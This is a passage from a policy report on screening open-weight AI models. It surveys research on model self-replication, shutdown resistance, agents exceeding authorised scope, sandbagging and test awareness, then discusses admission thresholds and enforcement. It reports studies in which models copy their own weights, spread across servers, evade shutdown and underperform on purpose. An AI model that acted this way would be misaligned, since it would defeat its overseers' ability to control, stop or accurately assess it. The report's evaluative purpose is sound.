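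## Tests for self-replication and loss of control

Chinese models have no public scores for nuclear hazards, but several research groups have tested whether the models can copy themselves to other computers. Some models can, at least in laboratories where the researchers made the task easier than it would be on the open internet. Loss of control is harder to test because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and the same model can behave very differently from one test to the next.

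### The steps of self-replication

To copy itself, a model has to do four things, and a tester can score each one:

1. Obtain computing power, by renting a machine or breaking into one.
2. Get hold of its own weights and move them to that machine.
3. Start the copy, which means installing the necessary software and getting the new model to respond.
4. Keep the copy running and hold on to the machine.

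UK AISI built a benchmark called RepliBench around these steps. Its 20 groups of tasks are simplified versions of real actions, such as passing the identity checks for a financial service or buying computing power from a cloud company. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the early result that, in 15 of the 20 groups, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts would meet it.

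UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that success rates on a set of 11 RepliBench tasks rose from less than 5 per cent for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60 per cent for two frontier models by summer 2025. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to start a copy of themselves on a machine and keep access to that machine.

A model has to complete all the steps in a row, which is much harder than completing each one separately. With a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent steps, it would finish the sequence only 13 per cent of the time. In the real world it would also have to avoid detection. In 2025, UK AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed outside controlled environments.

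### The Fudan University studies

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested self-replication from start to finish. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), they gave two open-weight models control of a computer and told each to replicate itself there. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy was running at the end. Neither model ever refused, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five.

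With only ten trials, Qwen's true success rate could be as low as about 56 per cent. A bigger weakness is that the copy ran on the same machine as the original. The model's weights and the software to run it were already in its starting folder, so it did not have to find another computer, break into anything or stay hidden. Pan and colleagues say they first achieved replication between two machines on a local network, but moved to a single isolated machine for safety.

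Their second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models ten times each. Eleven models replicated themselves at least once. Qwen2.5 32B and a much larger model from the French company Mistral succeeded most often, seven times each. Qwen2.5 14B, which can run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

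This time the models had to get access to a second machine, which was actually a separate software environment on the same server. The instructions included the login details, and the model's files included scripts for starting it. But the researchers left some required software off the installation list, so the models had to notice what was missing.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own models posed little risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies did not bring out their models' full ability. They may be right, but the tests also differed. Google DeepMind's tests involved Google's real cloud platform, while the Fudan researchers built a small local imitation of one. The Fudan results are good evidence that an open-weight model can set up a working copy of itself once it has a suitable computer, which is most of step three, but they provide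 little evidence about whether the model could get that computer.

### Breaking into the next machine

Air and colleagues, of Palisade Research, addressed that gap in May 2026. Their models had to break into a second server before copying anything to it. The table compares the results for Qwen models with those from Fudan:

| Model | Year of test | Help given to the model | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
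| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | Same machine, all files supplied | 9 of 10 trials |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2025 | Login details and start-up scripts | 7 of 10 trials |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2025 | Login details and start-up scripts | 3 of 10 trials |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 2026 | Address of a weakly protected server | 9 of 47 trials, leaving out 77 refusals |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2026 | Address of a weakly protected server | 0 of 25 trials, leaving out 1 refusal |
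| Qwen3.6 35B | 2026 | Address of a weakly protected server | 4 of 31 trials |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 2026 | Address of a weakly protected server | 16 of 48 trials, leaving out 11 refusals |

Refusals lower the score considerably. Qwen3.5 122B succeeded in 19 per cent of the trials in which it cooperated but only 7 per cent of all trials. The higher figure is the better guide for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusal training. The refusals were also inconsistent. The model refused 62 per cent of the time against one server, never against the next, and 78 per cent of the time at the following stage.

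Qwen3.5 122B took full control of the server in 64 per cent of the trials in which it did not refuse, so most of its failures came later, during the copying. According to Air and colleagues, late failures usually happened because a transfer took too long or the model filled its context window. Better supporting software might fix both problems.

In one demonstration, Qwen3.6 27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next machine by itself. The chain took two hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

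American models improved rapidly at the same task. Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of trials. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. The weights of both models are on Anthropic's servers, so the models could not copy themselves and installed a copy of Qwen instead. A strong hosted model can therefore help a weaker open-weight model spread.

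The servers in these tests were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details in places where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers also told the models where to find the first target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable processors.

### Household devices

A self-replicating model would have far more machines to copy itself to if it were small enough to run on cheap equipment. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied this possibility at Anthropic, using devices such as television boxes. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole replication sequence in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.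 One model with nine billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 at this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They thought a replicator of this kind might take days to double in number, but would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that Anthropic removed some security steps from the tests. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics raised the more serious objection that the experiments did not show self-replication, because the model controlling them ran elsewhere. If copies depend on a controller on another machine, switching off that machine can stop them all. Because Anthropic has a commercial interest,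 an independent group should repeat the GLM-5.2 test before a government relies on it.

### Self-replication in a model that people already copy

An open-weight model's weights are already public. In some of the Palisade tests, the agents downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it. A screener can therefore assume that an open-weight model can obtain a copy of its weights, and concentrate on whether it can gain and keep access to computers.

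Self-replication differs from ordinary copying because nobody is responsible for the copies. A company that downloads Qwen pays for the machine, knows the model is there, and can turn it off. A copy on a stolen server has no such operator, and the server's owner may not know the copy exists.

The number of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. A copy that attacks *n* machines and succeeds with probability *p* makes *np* new copies on average, so *np* must be greater than one. At Qwen3.6 27B's success rate of 33 per cent, each copy would need to make four attempts. At 6 per cent, it would need 17. Each replication in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a security-industry figure that Air and colleagues cite. That would leave plenty of time for 17 attempts,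 but on the real internet the model might not find even one suitable target.

Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that current large models need so much computing power that their covert spread would be easy to detect. Few stolen machines could run Kimi K3, for example. The much smaller Qwen3.6 27B needs only one data-centre processor, so it is a more plausible replicator.

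Screening rules based on training compute would therefore tend to select the wrong models for this hazard. Qwen2.5 72B, which replicated itself in nine of ten trials at Fudan, was trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold for heavier duties. Qwen3.6 27B would reach that threshold only if Alibaba had trained it on about 62 trillion tokens.

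A model could also reproduce by training a successor instead of copying its file. Hintze did this with tiny models of up to about 1.2 million weights, and some of their mistakes passed to later generations, so the models could evolve. He found the method currently too expensive for large models. Copying the file is much cheaper and produces an exact duplicate, which defenders can recognise more easily.

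Refusing to admit a model would give a country little protection against self-replication, because someone could start the model abroad and it could spread by breaking into computers inside the country. The test results would still help the people who defend those computers, since they would show which models can spread and what hardware those models need.

### Ability and tendency

All these researchers told the models to replicate. That is the right test for misuse, in which a criminal deliberately releases a model, but loss of control also includes cases where a model does something nobody wanted. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, even though their ability to replicate had risen so much.

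A model's tendencies are hard to measure because they depend on the circumstances. Air and colleagues describe an experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the conditions, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control group. A tester who had tried only the control conditions would have concluded that the model almost never did this.

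A capability test can stop once the model succeeds, because that proves it has the ability, but good behaviour in a hundred situations does not prove that a model will behave well in the next one.

### Tests of unrequested copying and shutdown

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has tried to measure whether models, including Chinese ones, tend to replicate themselves without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which researchers give an agent an ordinary job on a computer cluster, never mention replication, and see whether it starts making copies of itself. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues applied this approach to 21 models, with ten trials for each task.

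In one task, the model ran an online service that had too much traffic. Adding a few copies of the service was a reasonable solution, so the researchers counted how often the model made more than it needed. In the other task, an automated process kept shutting copies down, and the model had to keep the service available. The researchers also recorded whether it set up a new, separate deployment that the process would not reach. The table gives the share of trials, in per cent:

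| Model | Too many copies, traffic task | Too many copies, shutdown task | Separate deployment, shutdown task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B (with reasoning) | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10 | 80 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 90 | 40 |

The ranking nearly reverses between the two tasks. A government that used only the traffic task would rate the Claude models as very safe and Qwen2.5 72B as dangerous, and one that used only the shutdown task would conclude the opposite. This is a good reason not to base a verdict on a single test of a model's tendencies.

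Zhang, Yu and colleagues also combined the results into a risk score:

R = S × (½O + ½A)

where S is the share of trials in which the model made at least one copy, O is the share in which it made too many, and A is the total number of copies, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The score separates ability from excess, since a model that copies well but stops in time gets a low score. But some of the published scores don't fit the formula. Qwen3 32B without reasoning made copies in every shutdown trial and too many in 40 per cent of them, so its score could not exceed 0.70, yet the paper gives 0.85. The counts are safer to use than the scores.

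The paper concludes that more than half the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. That conclusion seems too strong. Much of the "replication" consisted of using a standard command to add capacity, which human administrators do every day. The closed models ran on their developers' servers, so their copies on the cluster did not include the weights. In the shutdown task, the instructions told the model to keep the service running, so a model that set up a separate deployment was following its instructions, though it might have gone further than its owner would like.

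The Fudan studies' results on shutdown also need careful interpretation. In the first study, Pan and colleagues added code that detected a shutdown signal and ordered the model to replicate before the shutdown took effect. This shows that someone could build a system that is hard to turn off, but the model was following an order. The second study also reports cases in which a model working on something else detected a plan to shut it down and copied itself without explicit instructions to do so. Those cases are better evidence of a tendency to resist shutdown.

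### Acting beyond authorised scope

Zhang, Yu and colleagues varied the traffic task to test whether a model respects a limit. They told four models not to use or interfere with the cluster's resources, which ruled out making copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini made them in two of ten trials, down from nine. Qwen3 32B without reasoning still made copies in nine trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 did in all ten. The paper's figures show that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied fully, although its text says that both Claude models did.

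When the researchers added a warning that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini broke the rule in three of ten trials instead of two. They interpret this as a sign that the threat of shutdown can override a restriction, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance.

This kind of test would suit K3, because Moonshot itself has warned about the model's "excessive proactiveness". The test is also inexpensive and needs no secret material.

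The best-known case outside a laboratory involved American models. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents it was running in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company outside the exercise. A hacking score could have warned OpenAI that its agents were able to do this. OpenAI would also have needed to test whether the agents respected the limits of the exercise to predict that they would attack an outside company.

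The incident shows that agents exceeding their authorised scope is a practical danger, and that testing can itself cause harm if the isolation fails. It doesn't show how often agents behave this way, and it provides no direct evidence about Chinese models. OpenAI controlled the model and could cut off the agents. If an open-weight model did the same thing on a customer's computers, its developer could not intervene, and stopping it would depend on the customer noticing the problem.

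### The gap in developers' own policies

A government cannot expect developers' safety policies to cover these hazards thoroughly. Anthropic's policy originally treated autonomous replication as a reason for stronger protections, but reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from its thresholds for them in 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. Over the same period, models got much better at replication.

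In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. Total scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent. They found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that companies mostly described research they hoped to do. A company may do more in practice than its published policy promises.

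### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is the form of deception that matters most to a screener, because it can affect every capability test. A model that deliberately gave wrong answers to questions about pathogens, or gave up on a hacking task it could have finished, would look safer than it was.

UK AISI reports that models can underperform on dangerous tasks when a prompt tells them to, without getting worse at harmless ones. Even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier could do this subtly.

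There is much less evidence that models sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, without being prompted to. UK AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found none in which a model wrote about intending to underperform. If the transcripts are typical and the monitor works, the true rate of such visible reasoning is probably below about 0.11 per cent. The figure does not cover models that sandbag without writing down their reasons.

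Sandbagging can only lower a model's score, so it can make a dangerous model look weak enough to admit. This is another reason to trust a low score less than a high one.

A foreign developer that expected a government test could train its model to do badly on questions like those in the test. UK AISI found sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, harder to detect in models trained to imitate weaker ones than in models that were just told to underperform. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer has trained a model to sandbag, but a screener would have to check for it.

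### Test awareness

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. UK AISI searched the transcripts and found "a few cases" in which models noticed this and acted differently. Even ten such cases would be less than 0.4 per cent of the transcripts, though models may notice more often than they say so.

Test awareness most weakens tests of a model's tendencies. A model that detects a test may follow rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use, so a clean record is weaker evidence that it is safe. A model that treats the test as a game might instead break rules it would follow if it treated the consequences as real, and a screener might then refuse a model that behaves well in ordinary use. Officials cannot simply adjust the score unless they know which of these happened.

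More realistic tests and access to the weights would both help testers detect sandbagging. UK AISI has tried "deception probes", which look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity rather than its answers. On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that used only the answers got worse as tasks became harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a complicated task. One likely reason is that honest mistakes, which are common on hard tasks, can look like deliberate ones. The probes are not yet reliable enough to determine whether a model is sandbagging, but testers can try them on any model whose weights they hold.

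## Turning test results into a decision to admit or refuse

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, but neither American law nor the EU's AI Act sets a maximum acceptable score. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open-weight models in Europe, the United States and China, found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer may publish weights. To turn a score into a decision, officials need a threshold, a margin for ability the tests did not bring out, a comparison with capabilities people can already get, and a set of possible outcomes.

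### Thresholds and margins

A country should set its threshold by first deciding how much risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues define this tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. A government might, for example, accept no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people. All twelve companies they assessed scored below 25 per cent on defining a tolerance, often because their policies used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. Anthropic's draft bill puts numbers on severity, but it uses the words "foreseeable" and "near-term" instead of specifying a probability.

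Officials then have to work out which test score corresponds to that risk. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the result. A pathogen test measures only what the model enables. To estimate the other three, officials need intelligence about attackers and knowledge of public health, and their estimates will be rough.

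The margin covers the difference between what testers achieved and what determined users might achieve later. Suppose officials consider a model too dangerous if it can complete half of a set of attacks, and they expect better tools to add 15 percentage points to its score within a year. They might refuse an open-weight model that scores 35 per cent but refuse a hosted model only at 50 per cent, provided they retest it regularly and the provider can withdraw it. The 15 points would be a guess at first, but officials could improve the estimate by retesting old models with new tools.

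Tse and colleagues also want stricter limits for open-weight models. They wrote the framework at Concordia AI with staff from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so the recommendation goes against Z.ai's commercial interest. They don't apply the stricter limits to loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse. This is debatable, since agents in the Palisade tests replicated by downloading Qwen's public weights.

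### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other models and sources already make possible. If five available models give equally good advice about a pathogen, refusing a sixth deprives honest users of it and barely inconveniences an attacker. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, summarises a method from Kapoor and colleagues for assessing marginal risk:

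1. Specify the threat, such as a particular kind of attacker and attack.
2. Estimate the risk without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Collect evidence of how much the published weights add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The decision to admit or refuse a model depends heavily on which models it is compared with. K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best closed American models. GLM-5.2 is the better baseline for judging misuse risk, because safeguards limit what an attacker can get from the closed models.

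OpenAI used this kind of comparison before it published its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. The company's study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), explains that OpenAI gave more weight than in previous releases to how much the model would add to existing capabilities, because the company could do little after release. OpenAI used models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as baselines.

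*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a biological troubleshooting test. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models performed comparably. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Publishing gpt-oss therefore appeared to add little to the capability people already had access to, even though that capability was close to expert level on this test.

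A marginal-risk test can admit a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario. For example, a rule that admitted any model scoring up to three percentage points above the best one available could let scores rise from 20 to 50 per cent in ten releases without refusing any model. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure their risks against those of competitors.

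The report's remedy is to fix a tolerable level of risk first. Romney's 2024 bill did something similar by comparing each model with what a person could do without any frontier model. But refusing a model that exceeds a fixed limit isn't useful once equally dangerous models are available. The government should use the fixed limit to decide whether a model is dangerous, and a comparison with models already available to decide whether refusing it would help. If a model is dangerous but refusing it would achieve nothing, the government should put its effort into defences, such as better screening of DNA orders, and should not call the model safe.

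How much open-weight models add to the risk remains unclear, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges.

### Outcomes

A government has four main choices for each model:

- **Admit.** Anyone may host or use the model. This suits models well below the threshold.
- **Admit for approved hosts only.** Companies may offer the model if they check customers' identities, filter requests and watch for abuse.
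- **Delay.** Nobody may offer the model until a set date, which gives defenders time to prepare.
- **Refuse.** Nobody may offer the model until a later test or a change in the rules reverses the decision.

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a version of the second option, in which cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face would have to confirm that a foreign open model had passed American safety certification before hosting it. This would require American hosts to do much more than they do now. Remler, a former State Department official, notes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that Microsoft's documentation leaves customers to evaluate the Chinese open-weight models it offers.

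The China technology expert Samm Sacks argued that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, according to Semafor. This is a good answer to worries about data going to China but a weaker one to weapons risks, because a criminal can run the model on a private server without any filters.

Delay is most useful against hacking. UK AISI found that open models trailed by four to seven months, which gives defenders "a short window to prepare" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, but a new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop and distribute, so a delay of 30 or 90 days would do little against a biological threat.

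As a milder measure, the US Treasury and the White House science office considered making companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The aim was to discourage use of the models without banning them. Remler considers such labels meaningless without public test results, and a label based only on origin would give customers no information about weapons risks.

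### Safeguards and the lifetime of a verdict

For a hosted model, officials can make approval depend on safeguards. Stelling and colleagues describe this as an if-then rule: if a model reaches a certain level of capability, its safeguards must be correspondingly effective. For example, a model that did well on a pathogen test might have to block 99 per cent of dangerous requests in an independent trial.

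Graylin and Rosenwasser report in Lawfare that the US Commerce Department restricted access to Fable 5, citing a possible "jailbreak" of the model's hacking safeguards, and that access returned once Anthropic had added new safeguards. The model could remain just as capable because Anthropic controlled how people used it.

The same rule can't work for models with public weights, because users can remove their safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that users can also weaken the safeguards by accident, since further training on harmless data sometimes makes a model refuse less often. They add that developers who build on a model don't have to adopt later fixes. A developer's promise to improve K3's refusals should therefore have little effect on the decision to admit or refuse its weights.

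A decision to admit a model can also become outdated when someone builds better tools for it. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Officials who had tested that model without such a tool might have underestimated its hacking ability.

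Decisions to admit or refuse a model should have an expiry date, with an earlier retest if a powerful tool or derivative appears. Refusals should expire because better defences or equally capable rival models can remove the reason for them. If an open-weight model fails a retest, officials can still stop approved hosts from offering it and warn defenders.

### Errors in a year of screening

Even a good test is sometimes wrong, and dangerous models are probably rare. Suppose officials test 200 models a year, of which four are dangerous, and the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and clears 95 per cent of safe ones.

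Suppose officials screen 200 models a year, 4 of them dangerous, with a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. On average, the test catches 3.2 dangerous models and wrongly flags 9.8 safe ones, so only about a quarter of the 13 flagged models are dangerous. If each detection is independent, the chance of catching all four dangerous models is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so officials have a 59 per cent chance of missing at least one in a year.

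The table shows how the results change with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 of 4 | 9.8 | 59% |
| Test catches 95% of dangerous models | 3.8 of 4 | 9.8 | 19% |
| Test clears only 90% of safe models | 3.2 of 4 | 19.6 | 59% |
| One dangerous model a year | 0.8 of 1 | about 10 | 20% |
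| Eight dangerous models a year | 6.4 of 8 | 9.6 | 83% |
| Officials flag a model that fails either of two independent tests | 3.84 of 4 | 19.1 | 15% |

The chance of missing a dangerous model depends on how many models are dangerous and what share of them the test catches. The number of false alarms depends mostly on how many safe models the test clears. A second test helps a lot, but only if it can catch what the first one misses.

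The 59 per cent figure also depends on the test's mistakes being independent. If the four models came from the same base and shared a weakness that the test overlooked, officials might catch all of them or none. The chance of a miss would then be only 20 per cent, but every miss would let in four dangerous models.

Nobody knows the real rates. To measure them, testers would need models they already knew to be safe or dangerous, and the evidence on biology is too weak to sort models that way. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of compulsory verification, concedes that the necessary tests "don't exist yet".

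The example still helps to show when a refusal makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged model is dangerous, *H* the harm a refusal would prevent if it is, and *B* the benefit the country loses by refusing it. Refusal is worthwhile if

pH > B

Because *p* is about one quarter, *H* must be more than four times *B* to justify refusal. For a possible pandemic, *H* could easily be much larger than that. But *H* includes only the harm that refusal would prevent, so it may be small if an attacker can download the model anyway.

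If officials mistakenly admit a dangerous model, the mistake also affects later decisions. An equally dangerous successor would then add no marginal risk, so a rule based only on marginal risk would admit it too.

### The case for testing every model

In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), MacCarthy argues for mandatory safety testing of all models, wherever they come from. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that publishing a model's weights does not make it less dangerous, so it should not exempt the developer from testing. Cybersecurity researchers reported that K3, an open-weight model, had escaped its test environment, much as some closed models had, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. MacCarthy also wants the government to ban any model that fails, because otherwise the tests would have no consequences.

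This approach would treat dangerous American and Chinese models the same way, so Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the rule as protectionism. MacCarthy thinks that making access to the American market depend on safety would also give China a reason to cooperate.

By contrast, the US government left open models out of its voluntary testing framework in August 2026. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who thought the framework was never the right tool for K3 or Qwen because it relies on developers' cooperation.

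One objection to MacCarthy is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. This objection doesn't apply to a capability test run with the safeguards removed. That is a better answer than MacCarthy's own, which is that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards by distilling the model or training it further. A closed model's provider can detect and block some of these attempts, so his answer understates the difference between open and closed models.

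The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) makes the stronger objection that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so putting them through the same checkpoint would create paperwork without equal protection. Those differences are a good reason to use different margins and outcomes, but not to skip the test, since the answer to a biological question is equally dangerous whichever kind of model gives it.

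Opponents also doubt that China would take part. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) summarises the view of David Sacks, a former White House adviser, as a warning against "approval gates that Beijing will never walk through". Testers can download a model's weights without China's cooperation, but only once everyone else can too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models and accepts that they would be effective only if China took part. He would exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities, which would reduce false alarms. Anthropic would benefit if tests kept a cheaper rival off the market.

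### The case for restricting Chinese models

The best argument for restricting models by origin is that testing may come too late or miss something. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. AI models could be even harder to remove, because their derivatives are hard to trace.

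Excluding all 200 models in the example would eliminate the risk of admitting a dangerous one, but it would also keep out 196 safe models. It would also do little to prevent misuse. Amodei argues that a ban on use by American businesses would miss the likely attackers, who are rarely legitimate businesses. The Atlantic Council adds that bans can displace the harder work of setting security standards. The Huawei comparison is more convincing for the risk that a supplier harms its customers, especially in critical infrastructure, than for misuse.

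Remler proposes three steps as an alternative to both an immediate ban and inaction. First, CAISI would test Chinese models quickly and publish the results, working with allies where possible. NIST would then issue voluntary standards, which could become binding through government contracts, as NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive information did for defence contractors. Finally, the Commerce Department would use its ICTS authority to restrict particular models, developers or uses. Businesses, allies and courts would be more likely to accept restrictions if they could see the evidence behind them.

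Remler's proposal would improve on a ban without published tests, but it doesn't measure the risks that catastrophic-risk screening targets. Its tests cover jailbreaks, hijacked agents, hidden backdoors and agreement with a foreign adversary's ideology, but not pathogens or self-replication. A model could fail for repeating Beijing's position on Taiwan, or pass and still help someone make a virus. The ICTS authority also wouldn't cover an equally dangerous model from Canada.

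Remler expects no current Chinese model to come close to passing. The prediction may be correct, but publishing it before anyone has written the standard makes it easier for Beijing to call the process a ban in disguise. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain against copying any American ban. It criticises both Washington and Beijing for concentrating on who may have AI models instead of what the models do.

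### The case for admitting open models

Supporters of open models argue that refusing a model could make a country less safe. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories by 3 August, argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers, adapt it to its systems and search for flaws without sending sensitive data to another company. If everyone relied on a few closed models, one failure could affect many defenders at once.

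A serious argument against refusing a model over its hacking capabilities is that refusal might stop law-abiding defenders from using a model that criminals already have. Defenders gain less from the model if they are slow to fix the flaws they find with it, but even then early warning of those flaws has some value.

The argument is weaker for biology. Amodei worries that a capable model might let attackers quickly weaponise a virus using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to build. He thinks rigorous tests should determine whether access helps attackers or defenders more. Current tests cannot fully determine this, because a virology test score doesn't measure how quickly a country could produce and distribute a vaccine. Officials should therefore assess the balance separately for each hazard rather than assume that findings about hacking apply to pathogens.

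Supporters of open models also argue that restrictions protect the largest AI companies from competition. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that nearly 200 start-ups told the administration they depended on Chinese open-weight models because they could not afford frontier models. Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" under restrictions.

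That is a stronger objection to a ban by origin than to refusals based on tests. In the example, officials would still admit 187 of the 200 models. But the refused models might include the most capable ones, and access to the rest would do little to help a start-up that has built its product on one of them. Officials could reduce the harm by admitting a borderline model through approved hosts, or by letting hospitals, banks and security researchers use a refused model for defensive work.

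## Enforcing a refusal when the weights can be copied

A provider can switch off a hosted model for a whole country within hours. To enforce a refusal against an open-weight model, officials have to find the people who hold copies or make the copies hard to use. Their chances of success depend partly on how large the file is and what hardware the model needs.

### The cost of copying and running Kimi K3

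K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. A connection of one gigabit per second, which households in many cities can buy, would download them in about 3.1 hours. Running the model is harder, because it takes 18 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, and the model needs additional memory while it runs.

The real file is slightly larger. NVIDIA gives K3's format as MXFP4, in which each block of 32 four-bit numbers shares an eight-bit scaling factor. That adds a quarter of a bit per weight, which brings the file to about 1.49 terabytes and the number of accelerators to 19. Moonshot trained K3 to work at this precision from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the four-bit download is the full model, not a degraded copy.

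Accelerators usually come eight to a server, so K3 would need three servers. If each accelerator costs $3 an hour to rent, three servers cost $72 an hour, or about $3,500 for a weekend. That is too much for a casual user but not for a criminal group. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving many customers efficiently, but a single user can manage with fewer.

A patient user might not need accelerators with that much memory. According to Moonshot AI's model card, K3 contains 896 "experts", or groups of weights, and picks 16 of them for each token, so it uses only 104 billion weights at a time. The user could keep the file on a fast solid-state drive and load what each token needs, which is at most about 52 gigabytes. If the drive reads seven gigabytes a second, a token takes about seven seconds and a 1,000-token answer about two hours, or longer if the model reasons at length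 first. That is far too slow for hacking, where UK AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, but someone with a short list of questions about a pathogen could wait that long.

### Smaller versions

Other people also shrink models after release. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a derivative on Hugging Face, stores K3 at roughly 2.5 bits per weight, which would reduce the file to about 875 gigabytes. Researchers are working on methods that remove some weights and store the rest in fewer bits, as in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). A heavily compressed model usually loses some ability, but officials would have to test it to find out whether it had lost the dangerous capabilities.

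Distillation reduces the hardware much further. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen that it had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. The table compares file sizes, using figures for the smaller models from *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026):

| Model file | Size | Download at 1 gigabit per second | 80-gigabyte accelerators needed to hold it |
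|---|---|---|---|
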